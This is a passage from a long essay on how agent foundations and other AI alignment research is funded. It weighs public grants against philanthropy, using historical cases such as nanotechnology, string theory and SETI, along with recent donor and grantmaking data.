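On LessWrong, where Murphy had posted the same appeal, another commenter described a subtler possible harm. Universities might take up AI safety using today's dominant ideas, and better ideas would then spread slowly because so many people depended on the old ones. If the field had instead stayed outside the mainstream for one more year, it might have found an approach that would solve the problem two years faster. The commenter put the chance of something like this at 6% or more. A supporter of the campaign replied that extra funding was much more likely to speed the field up, and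 that AI safety researchers exaggerate the bad incentives in universities.

As a compromise, Murphy proposed asking NSF to fund only a narrow topic such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Most alignment researchers thought this topic useful, and Murphy suggested that concrete, empirical work was less likely than theory to stray from its purpose. The compromise would have protected the label "AI safety" by leaving out agent foundations.

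NSF chose water, chemical sensing and designs inspired by nature for the 2023 round. Its later $20 million programme on safe learning systems, for which it wanted theory tied to state-of-the-art AI, seems to have had a separate origin. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the programme, mentions a year of negotiation and Open Philanthropy's contribution. People in the field then disagreed about whether the funded researchers had relabelled their work. One person who had surveyed alignment research thought only one of these researchers was doing work relevant to very advanced AI, while someone who had read the project abstracts thought most of them might be.

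Murphy had warned that the surplus of private money might not last, while Habryka saw no substantial chance of its ending within a few years. It ended much sooner, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in November 2022. LessWrong's *Grants & Fundraising Opportunities*, an index of posts, lists John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* from July 2023. Habryka had posted an appeal for his own organisation a month earlier. This weakens the argument that the field did not need public money, but not the argument that public money distorts research.

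### Applying early to shape officials' tastes

In December 2025 Dusan Nesic argued that the fear of public money distorting the field is a reason to apply for it. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* predicts that governments will soon want to look strong on AI safety without knowing what to fund. Organisations with good government connections will gain a veneer of expertise and win grants for projects such as testing AI systems for bias or teaching people about misuse. Officials will come to see such projects as normal, so alignment researchers who apply later will have proposals that look strange by comparison.

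Nesic and Habryka therefore agree that a field's first public grants matter a great deal, and other evidence supports them. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026) reports that new projects in the European Union's research programmes cluster near existing themes much more than they would if researchers chose topics independently. Most of the expansion into new subjects happened in the earlier programmes.

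Applying takes a lot of time. Nesic cites an Australian study in which researchers spent an average of 34 working days on a proposal, and an American one in which astronomers and psychologists spent a combined 171 hours on each. European Union grants also require partners in several countries. Nesic offered help with the paperwork and admitted that applicants might end up working on whatever the government asked for. The lead researcher would have to prevent that, and the organisers would screen projects for relevance.

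Officials learn what a good project looks like mostly from the ones that get funded. The alignment projects most likely to get funded are either experiments on existing models or theoretical work from established disciplines. If Nesic's plan succeeds, officials may come to see that kind of work as normal, while agent foundations would still look strange to them. Kosoy's ARIA grant is the best counterexample, because it gave later public funders a precedent much closer to agent foundations.

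Some safety organisations have started to follow this advice. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post from July 2025, complained that they were not bidding for European money. By February 2026 the European Commission had chosen one of them, FAR.AI, to lead research on preventing the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). This is important safety work, but the Commission set the topic because it needed help enforcing the EU AI Act.

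### How a field could drift

The critics' fears are steps in a single process. A funder names a topic in a call, using words broad enough to attract many applicants. Researchers from neighbouring fields describe their work in those words and win most of the grants. The funder then needs reviewers who know the topic and picks them from its grantees. These reviewers prefer the questions they understand, so proposals on the original questions do worse with each round.

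Suppose researchers on the original questions submit a share *a* of the proposals, and people who accept those questions hold a share *p* of the seats on the panel. Suppose also that a proposal on the original questions is 2*p* times as likely to win as one from a neighbouring field, so that the odds are equal when the panel is evenly split. The original questions then get this share of the grants:

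2*pa* / (2*pa* + 1 − *a*)

If the funder draws the next panel from the winners, this share becomes the new *p*. The table assumes that a fifth of proposals concern the original questions and that the first panel is evenly split.

| Round | Share of grants if winners form the next panel | Share if the funder always keeps the panel evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 9% | 20% |
| 3 | 4% | 20% |
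| 4 | 2% | 20% |

The original questions die out in this example even though nobody is dishonest or hostile, because their researchers are outnumbered and each panel reflects the previous panel's choices. Under these assumptions, the questions survive only if more than a third of proposals address them. Reserving panel seats for these researchers stops the decline completely, but agent foundations has few people to fill them.

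A small percentage of a public programme can still be a large sum for agent foundations. Two per cent of a $50 million programme, for example, would be $1 million. The original researchers are worse off only if they lose something they already had, such as private donations, students or influence over what the field studies.

The weakest assumption is that reviewers favour work like their own. In the medical school experiment described earlier, evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own subject. That result may not apply to agent foundations, because the evaluators all worked in medicine and presumably agreed that the diseases were worth studying, while a learning theorist reviewing agent foundations may doubt that the problem exists.

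There is better evidence that people redescribe their work. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, describes competitions in which the US biomedical funder NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved towards the target topic, but both effects faded within four or five years. From the competitions scientists chose to enter, Myers estimated that they would want about $4 million, more than any of NIH's common grants provides, to make a new project 30% different from their earlier work.

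A grant the size of ARIA's theory awards would therefore attract mainly people who already worked close to the topic or could present their work that way. Changing direction is probably easier for a mathematician, who has no laboratory to refit, but learning a new field still takes years. However, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

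Two other studies looked at what grantees published. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British researchers in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those whose funder chose the topic changed direction more than those who proposed their own, but both groups tended to drift back towards their earlier work after their grants ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear difference between the two kinds of grant in Norway and Switzerland. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive subject, but the rest of the researchers' output changed little.

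Public money seems to change what researchers promise to study more than what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and American health programmes and finds that funders' strategies altered the projects they paid for more than the resulting papers. The study attributes this to constraints on how health research is done, but applicants who told funders what they wanted to hear would produce the same pattern. *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), written by American particle physicists, warns of similar behaviour in scientists "rephrasing their existing programs to capture new funding". It suggests that governments match every new dollar for a chosen topic with a dollar for research on any topic. The physicists were lobbying for their own field, but the idea would also suit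 agent foundations, provided that some of the unrestricted money reached people outside physics departments.

On this evidence, established researchers mostly keep their interests after a targeted grant. They can go back to their old questions because somebody will usually fund those too. An agent foundations researcher who spends three years on a neighbouring topic may find that nobody will pay for the old one, so public money could change what the original researchers study more than what newcomers study. These studies also don't cover students, who have no earlier direction to return to.

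The effect may also be larger across a whole system than for any one grantee. In a dissertation covering nearly 120,000 grants from 22 Danish and British funders, Madsen found that the money was concentrated on a narrow range of topics, partly because the funders had similar priorities and criteria. Such funders will probably find the same proposals strange.

But alignment research has drifted even with little government funding. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the field selects for people working on easy problems, and that even capable researchers flinch away from the hard ones. It does not blame public money, and private donors and AI companies paid for most of this work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI research moved from universities to companies, which had the resources it needed. A critic of public funding has to show that it would cause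 more drift than these other sources, and the best place to look for evidence is the history of other speculative fields.

### Nanotechnology

Habryka's example began in 1981, when the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed building complex objects by positioning molecules so that each chemical reaction happened at a chosen spot. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reports that he named the machines that would do this "assemblers" in 1986 and published a detailed analysis, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. Like MIRI's papers, *Nanosystems* worked out what an ideal device could do before anyone knew how to build one.

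The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that the initiative gives no grants but coordinates the agencies that do. Those agencies spent almost half a billion dollars in 2001 and nearly $1.5 billion in 2009. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) notes that the initiative defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. Chemists, materials scientists and chip designers were already working at that scale, so they could apply without changing their research much.

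Drexler argues in *Nanotechnology* that specialists in many fields used the broad definition of nanotechnology to attach the glamour of his idea to unrelated research. He says they then had a reason to disown the idea itself, because public fear of it might threaten their funding. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that the technology Drexler envisioned could be catastrophic. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinning chemist and the initiative's best-known scientific advocate, replied in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute attributes his reply to worry about government funding.

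Smalley also argued on technical grounds that an assembler would need more tiny manipulators to control a reaction than would fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. Drexler answered that his designs did not pick up atoms with fingers, and that enzymes already guide molecules into place without fingers. A reader without a chemistry degree could hardly tell who was right, and neither man had an experiment that settled the question.

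In a 2003 law, Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, could be used for manufacturing. This was a safer question than Drexler's broader one, whether people could build systems that manufacture complex products with molecular precision. The council's committee chose to consider both.

The committee concluded that researchers could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict what they would achieve or which research path would lead to them. It did not say that Drexler was wrong, and it recommended funding investigators who can produce experimental demonstrations linked to abstract models. An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, reports that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even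 to the basic experiments the committee wanted. An earlier article in the same journal argues that Congress clearly meant some of the money for molecular manufacturing.

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council did pay for a test. In 2008 it gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler, a five-year grant of more than £1.5 million to try positioning atoms mechanically. The council's usual procedures could evidently accommodate the idea once an established experimenter had turned it into something that could be checked with a microscope. Moriarty's group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pushing on them, which is still far from building a molecular factory.

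The American agencies never really judged molecular manufacturing, since they ignored the one official review that recommended experiments. They didn't take its money either, because it had hardly any before 2000. But Drexler lost the word "nanotechnology" and, after Smalley's attack, much of his respectability. This is good evidence for relabelling and for the loss of standing that critics of NSF feared, but weak evidence that the idea would have flourished without the initiative, because private donors were free to pay for the experiments throughout and did very little.

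Some work on the subject also continued. GiveWell found in 2015 that academics paid little explicit attention to Drexler's proposal but were actively developing possible routes to it, such as building structures out of DNA. Agent foundations may have fewer such routes, since neighbouring fields are less likely to solve its problems by accident. A panel that followed the committee's advice would turn away any theorist who could not offer a demonstration.

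### Quantum foundations

Quantum mechanics predicts experimental results extremely well, but physicists have never agreed on what it implies about the world. For decades most of them thought that working on the question would waste a career. John Bell, who made the most important advance in 1964, treated quantum foundations as a hobby. His job at the CERN laboratory near Geneva was to work on particle physics and accelerators.

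Bell's result is easiest to understand through a later version that presents it as a game. Two players sit in separate rooms, and someone tosses a coin for each. Each player sees only their own coin and answers yes or no. They win if their answers match, except when both coins land heads, in which case their answers must differ. Players can win at most 75% of the time if they can only agree on a plan beforehand, but about 85% if they measure a pair of entangled particles, which have linked quantum states. Bell showed that an argument about the nature of reality implied a difference that a laboratory could measure.

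This did not immediately bring in money or jobs. John Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test at Berkeley in 1972, largely with borrowed and salvaged equipment, and Clauser then failed to find a university post. When Alain Aspect first told Bell about his plan for further tests, Bell asked whether he had a permanent job. Aspect carried out those tests, which were more convincing, in France in the early 1980s.

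Private donors later helped people who worked on such questions openly. BlackBerry co-founder Mike Lazaridis gave C$100 million to set up the Perimeter Institute in Ontario, which made quantum foundations one of its subjects. Canada's federal government added C$50 million in its 2007 budget. In the United States, the Foundational Questions Institute started in 2005 with $6.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation and made 30 grants totaling about $2 million in its first round.

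Far more public money came through quantum information, the study of how to compute and communicate with quantum systems. In 1991 Artur Ekert showed that two people could use Bell's result to detect an eavesdropper on a secret key. In 2018 the European Union launched a ten-year, €1 billion programme in quantum technology, and Congress authorised about $1.2 billion for the field over five years. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments on entanglement.

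In this case, a large public programme in a neighbouring field helped a speculative one, but unevenly. It created hundreds of jobs for people who understood entanglement and could referee a paper on Bell's theorem without thinking the subject disreputable. Questions about what entangled particles can do became part of a growing industry. The question of which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true has no obvious use in a secure network, and researchers who care about it still rely more on philosophers, small private grants and jobs they got for doing something else. This is a mild version of the drift in the model, except that the original questions seem to have gained in absolute terms.

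The closest equivalent for agent foundations would be a theorem that measurably changed how real AI systems behave. Logical induction has not led to one in ten years, but Bell's theorem also had little practical use in 1974, ten years after it was published.

### String theory

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and may unite gravity with the other forces. It has received public funding for about half a century without experimental confirmation. If the strings are as small as physicists usually suppose, observing them directly would take about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator.

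At first, string theory depended on individual patrons, as Solomonoff's work did. After most physicists lost interest in the mid-1970s, John Schwarz stayed at the California Institute of Technology for 12 years without tenure, thanks largely to his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. In 1984, Schwarz and Michael Green found that terms that seemed to make the theory inconsistent cancelled exactly. Within a few years, string theory had become a leading subject in theoretical particle physics.

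Governments never had to issue a call for string theory. NSF and the US Department of Energy paid for it out of their ordinary grants for high-energy theory, so neither published a separate total. Around 2010, the department was spending roughly $60 million a year on all theoretical particle physics, and only part of that went to string theory. The grant referees were particle theorists, many of whom worked on string theory themselves or had students who did.

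In the model used earlier, if one approach accounts for 80% of proposals and its supporters also form the panels, it wins 87.5% of the grants, leaving 12.5% for rivals that submitted 20% of the proposals. Lee Smolin, who worked on a rival to string theory, argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists dominated hiring and funding in roughly this way, at the expense of other approaches to quantum gravity. But NSF also supported those other approaches, including Abhay Ashtekar's group at Pennsylvania State University, and string theory attracted young physicists partly because it kept producing results they found impressive.

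Some of those results also impressed outsiders. In 1991 four physicists used string theory to count certain curves on a six-dimensional geometric space. For one family of curves they predicted 317,206,375. Two mathematicians had calculated 2,682,549,425 by computer, but they then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave the physicists' number. The match showed people with no stake in physics that the theory contained real mathematics, though it did not show that the universe is made of strings.

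String theory therefore shows that public funders can be extremely patient with speculative theory when the referees already belong to the field. That is little help to agent foundations, which has no departments to supply such referees. String theory also gives some support to the commenter who feared that a field could settle on a paradigm too early, though here the paradigm was itself highly speculative and only may have been adopted too early. If governments built a community of agent foundations referees, its members might keep approving one another's work long after outsiders had stopped finding uses for it. Results that other people can check and did not expect, like the count of curves, would give some protection against this.

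### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly involves looking for radio signals from other civilisations. It had scientific approval but faced political opposition. In 1982 a National Academies survey of priorities in astronomy recommended a modest, long-term search. But Senator William Proxmire had given the subject one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful spending in 1978, and he persuaded Congress to cut off its money for the 1982 fiscal year. Carl Sagan talked him out of opposing it the following year.

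NASA began a full survey in October 1992 on a budget of about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of the agency's spending. Congress cancelled it a year later. Senator Richard Bryan, who led the opposition, said he hoped the cancellation would end the hunt for Martians at the taxpayer's expense.

Donors from the technology industry took over. The SETI Institute, a nonprofit in California, raised private money to continue the targeted part of the survey as Project Phoenix, which ran from 1995 to 2004 with equipment lent by NASA. Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, gave more than $25 million towards a new array of radio telescopes. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for a search called Breakthrough Listen. Without adjusting for inflation, that is nearly as much per year as NASA had been spending. Private money did not cover all the operating costs,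 and Allen's telescopes shut down for several months in 2011 because the University of California, Berkeley, which ran the site, had lost state and federal money for operating it.

The scientists kept much the same question and many of the same methods after they lost their public funding. If their field had depended on a government call for proposals every two years, they would have had to change subjects by 1994. Agent foundations is exposed to the same kind of politics. A hostile politician could easily make a grant for studying an imaginary agent that picks up the wrong banknote sound absurd, and the sums involved are small enough to cut without hurting any large constituency.

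Public money did influence the field when some of it returned. NASA had meanwhile built up a programme in astrobiology, which looks for signs of any kind of life, and SETI researchers began to describe their targets as "technosignatures", signs of technology that a telescope might detect along with signs of biology. In 2020 NASA gave a group of astronomers a grant of less than $300,000 to study what solar panels and industrial pollution would look like on a distant planet. This fitted the work NASA's planet hunters already did, while private donors still funded most of the search for radio messages.

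## Whether the work should stay with philanthropy

Private donors kept the search for extraterrestrial intelligence going after Congress stopped paying for it. Agent foundations has had donors from the beginning, so perhaps it does not need public money.

The best-known argument for this sort of philanthropy is "hits-based giving", set out in 2016 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. He compared a foundation to a venture capital firm, which can do well despite many failures if a few investments succeed spectacularly. One of his examples was the contraceptive pill, which was also one of the five innovations in the TRACES study. The heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the critical early research in the 1950s. Karnofsky concluded that a foundation looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, since projects that have both can usually find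 money elsewhere.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, gives a different defence in *Just Giving* (2018). He is mostly a critic of large foundations, because they answer to neither voters nor customers. But he thinks they can be justified in a democracy if they run slow, risky experiments that companies avoid because they aren't profitable and politicians avoid because of the next election. Agent foundations fits that description well. In Reich's account, though, the experiment eventually ends and the public decides whether the state should take over what worked, so his argument doesn't support leaving the work with philanthropy permanently.

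Private funders also have practical advantages. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on grants, is willing to support individuals. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, with a charity receiving the money on his behalf. The fund had awarded $200,000 for Wentworth's work before its evaluators finished the round. Another theorist, James Payor, had an advance of $210,000, slightly more than the evaluators eventually recommended.

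Donors can also be quick. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's $160 million grant in six weeks, while NSF took more than six months over ordinary proposals. But some donors are slower. Oliver Habryka's new platform for pooling private donations, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), promised recommendations two months after its first deadline, and anyone who applied a day late would wait five months.

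Hits-based giving is less of an advantage in a tiny field, where there are few grants to make. Suppose each grant has an independent 5% chance of a great success. A funder who makes 100 grants has a 99% chance of at least one hit, but a funder who makes ten has only a 40% chance. Ten grants might cover much of agent foundations, and their outcomes would be correlated, because nearly all of them would fail if theories of ideal agents turned out to have no bearing on real AI. Such grants make most sense as a small part of a large, varied portfolio. Coefficient Giving has such a portfolio, but so does a government, as the Air Force's information science programme showed.

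### How much money reaches the field

The shortage of private money that followed the collapse of FTX is over. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the foundation expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, cites an estimate that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending.

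Very little of this visibly goes to agent foundations. The clearest figures are SFF's. It recommended $34.3 million in 2025, including seven grants to people and groups close to the field. They are shown here in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average of all evaluators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 | 593 |
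| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 258 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 0 | 63 | 202 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | 43 | 97 | 0 | 25 | 165 |
| CORAL, Kosoy's organisation | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 | 140 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | 0 | 64 | 0 | 15 | 79 |
| **Total** | **634** | **691** | **0** | **342** | **1,667** |

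The total is about 5% of the round. SFF does not classify its grants this way, so which ones to count is a matter of judgement. Adding three organisations that do related work, PIBBSS, the Topos Institute and Live Theory, would bring the total to about $3 million, but much of that depended on other donors matching it.

SFF's method suits divisive proposals. Its 12 evaluators worked in three tracks and estimated how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. The fund then added up the three tracks' recommendations, plus an amount based on the average evaluator. The Fairness track recommended no money for any of the seven, but it could not stop the other tracks from funding them. A panel that averaged scores could have rejected all seven because of that track's opposition.

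The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It is harder to establish how much other donors give to agent foundations, because they usually sort their grants into broader categories. Coefficient Giving funds the field in at least two ways. It helps support Kosoy's work, and it pays for Resolution, though most of that grant will presumably go to other research.

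The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small and speculative projects, made more than 820 grants across all its subjects between 2017 and 2026. The grants totalled just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000 each.

### Why rich donors may overlook small grants

Muehlhauser complains that Coefficient Giving has too few people to choose grants. He expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that comes to nearly $17,000 an hour, so a $200,000 grant to a theorist would merit about 12 hours. In 2016 Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At $17,000 an hour, spending that long would displace about $1.7 million in other grants, as much as SFF recommended for all seven recipients in the table.

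The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, questioned whether grantmakers were so scarce. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations still lacked money because nobody at Coefficient Giving had time to look at them again. Another commenter asked why the foundation did not investigate each grant less thoroughly.

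Julian Hazell, who recently left Coefficient Giving, agrees with Muehlhauser. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He regularly saw promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody could evaluate them properly. Hazell and Muehlhauser were both trying to recruit grantmakers, so they had some reason to stress the shortage. But if they are roughly right, a small field that takes weeks to understand will tend to miss out on funding, whatever donors think of it.

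Lightcone Commons has a similar problem. It pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, which is $4,000 for a $200,000 theory grant and $200,000 for a $10 million grant to a large organisation. An evaluator who cared only about the fee would assess large organisations rather than read papers on logical uncertainty.

A donor could solve this cheaply by hiring one person who already knows the field and giving them a few million dollars a year to distribute. But everyone in agent foundations would then depend on that person's opinion of their work.

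### The closure of MIRI's team

Researchers in agent foundations can depend on a few people's opinions, as some did at MIRI in 2024. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful as AI improved rapidly that its work would produce significant results in time.

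MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group whose donations MIRI would handle. They decided against both.

Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserve. It was hiring people for communications and policy work because it now believed that only an international halt to frontier AI research was likely to prevent a catastrophe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he still thought the world was better off with the research than without it.

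Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI's deliberations, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. More than a month after leaving he had no funding, so he opened a page where members of the public could pay him directly. He said he would much prefer that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. Philanthropy had not spared him this sort of paperwork, though its supporters often say that it does.

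The closure is strong evidence that private patronage can be fragile, but weaker evidence that donors had abandoned the subject. The following year's SFF round included $593,000 for the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI theorist, and SFF named MIRI as the charity to receive half of it. One person had drafted an open letter against the closure but, after talking to the team, decided that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that was not hopeful about their research.

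A government could have made the same decision as Soares and Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy's advisors raised much the same doubt about short timelines in 2016, and officials who shared it might well have cut the funding sooner. But the researchers would have been less vulnerable with grants from several funders who disagreed about timelines.

### Fashions among donors

Other donors had also been losing interest. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, gave $25,000 in 2024 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. He wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that the large AI safety funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability, and that mainstream technical funders preferred applied research. He feared that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, which might be easier to fund, and urged it to "embrace the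 weird".

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that there was a better reason for the change. She had seen many attractive theories come to nothing because their authors never had to connect them to anything testable. Another commenter asked whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have got into a programme that prioritised quick feedback from existing systems. PIBBSS's research director thought they would, and that Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from engaging with the industrial advances of their day.

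Ammann may be right about the theories, but the exchange shows that private funders can push researchers towards testable work on current AI, much as NSF's call did. Hazell's description of his job suggests how this happens. A grantmaker can ask an applicant to expand one line of work and shrink another, or make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. He adds that donors sometimes firmly prefer not to fund projects their staff would like to support.

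Coefficient Giving is also relying less on applications. Muehlhauser says his team now spends more of its time deciding what new organisations the field needs and recruiting people to found them. It closed a public call for proposals on AI governance to free up staff. This approach is sensible for a funder that knows what it wants, but it is unlikely to reach a researcher whose main contribution is an unexpected question.

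EA Funds says its new Transformative AI Fund accepts unsolicited applications because some of the best projects may be ones nobody thought to request. The fund started with only about $1 million and usually makes grants of less than $150,000.

Adding public money would not necessarily bring in different opinions. Ammann, for example, left PIBBSS for ARIA, where she now directs Safeguarded AI. Soares and Yudkowsky, who lost hope in MIRI's team, are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. No evaluator there can veto a grant that someone else wants to make, which limits the damage if several of them share a blind spot.

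### Whether public budgets are any steadier

Defenders of philanthropy can point to recent instability at the US National Science Foundation, which cancelled more than a thousand grants in spring 2025. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused and provided about $8.75 billion, but the administration proposed deep cuts again for fiscal 2027. Researchers therefore have to plan for possible large cuts each year, even when Congress preserves most of the funding.

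Private funding has been at least as erratic. FTX's donations vanished within days in 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 because its managers wanted to do other things. The fund's head also blames legal complications in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics were often the most exciting, but they took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the charity that housed the fund. Donors evidently also find it difficult to pay people without institutions. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund.

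Public funders have one source of stability that small private ones lack. Universities and their representatives in Congress defend NSF's budget every year, and a proposal to halve it alarms people in every state. If a few donors lose interest in agent foundations, hardly anyone outside the field will notice. But the same members of Congress would probably not defend one small grant for studying ideal agents, and they might even attack it.

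A researcher benefits from having both public and philanthropic funders. Suppose each has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing both in that year is 4%. If both follow the advice of the same few experts, the chance could be close to 20%.

### The democratic objection

Reich objects to private control partly on tax grounds. An American in the top tax bracket who deducts a $100 donation saves up to $35, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost of a research agenda they did not choose. The donor can also change the agenda without explaining why. If the research concerns a technology that could affect everyone, the public has a fairly strong claim to a say in it.

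Philanthropic donors may also have a conflict of interest. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, were early investors in Anthropic, and much of the new philanthropic wealth belongs to employees of AI companies. Such donors might prefer research that makes existing products safer over research suggesting that companies should build something else or stop. Public funding does not fully solve this, because OpenAI helped fund the Alignment Project.

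One reply to the democratic objection is that a few million dollars for mathematics gives a donor very little power over anyone. The objection is much stronger when foundations run schools or write AI policy. Private donors also don't prevent a government from funding rival research.

Another reply is that the most suitable public money is not very democratic either. Voters have no influence over which category theorists an ARIA director funds, and Parliament exempted the agency from Britain's Freedom of Information Act. A conventional research council is more open about its procedures, but its panels would probably reject more of this work. Still, ministers have to answer to Parliament for ARIA's existence and budget, and donors have no such duty. A private funder could meet part of the objection by publishing its reasons and rejected options, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016.

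### What the alternatives would cost

Several arrangements fall between permanent philanthropy and complete reliance on the state. To compare their costs, suppose that agent foundations has 20 full-time researchers at $200,000 each, including overheads. That makes $4 million a year, or 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. Kosoy's small group spent about $400,000 in a year, so the figure per person is plausible. Ignoring inflation, ten years would cost roughly this:

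| Arrangement | Donors pay | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy alone | $40 million | Nothing |
| Philanthropy for seven years, then the state | $28 million, plus $8 million held in reserve | $12 million |
| A joint fund with equal shares | $20 million | $20 million |
| A permanent endowment | $100 million at the start | Nothing |
| An endowment that runs out after ten years | $32 million at the start | Nothing |
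| Public money for the eight researchers nearest to established fields | $24 million | $16 million |

All of these sums are small by the standards of AI funding. The harder problem is deciding who chooses the researchers.

### Philanthropy first, then the state

Reich's view implies that donors should support agent foundations until it is ready for public money. Ammann proposed a scale for judging when an idea has reached that point, modelled on the "readiness levels" engineers use to rate how close a technology is to practical use. Ideas at levels 1 to 3 need somewhere to be tried out quickly. By levels 5 to 7, they have entered wider debate and have some evidence that outsiders can understand. She thought PIBBSS should help ideas up to about that point, after which they could gain support without its help.

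A reasonable test of whether agent foundations is ready for public funding would be whether researchers in another field had started using its definitions on their own problems. A public funder would also need enough independent referees and a way to employ people without university posts, as ALTER did with Kosoy.

Donors should not leave as soon as the first public grant arrives. When the Alignment Project's second round did not take place, a researcher whose private funder had already withdrawn would have had no funding. The $8 million reserve in the table would cover the whole field for two years if a government programme ended.

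Starting with philanthropy and moving to public funding later may take too long. Solomonoff's theory needed almost 30 years to become a normal subject for research grants, and transformative AI may well arrive sooner than that. The work could easily end up with only philanthropic funding.

### Joint funds

Governments and donors can also fund research together from the start, as they did in the Alignment Project, where companies and charities added to the government's money. This gave the state a large role in a field where private spending had been modest. The project began with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, which funds Transformer, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before.

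A newer funding call is more open to people outside universities. In June 2026, ARIA joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation in offering up to $10 million for research on large groups of interacting AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, independent researchers could apply for grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million. Agent foundations researchers who study when one agent can trust another might have found a suitable project, but the partners had chosen the topic.

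How a joint fund makes decisions matters more than how many partners it has. Suppose three funders each have an independent 30% chance of liking an unusual proposal. The proposal has about a 3% chance of being funded if all three must agree, and about a 66% chance if any one of them can approve it. Partners who have to put their names to the same list of grants will probably insist on something close to unanimous approval.

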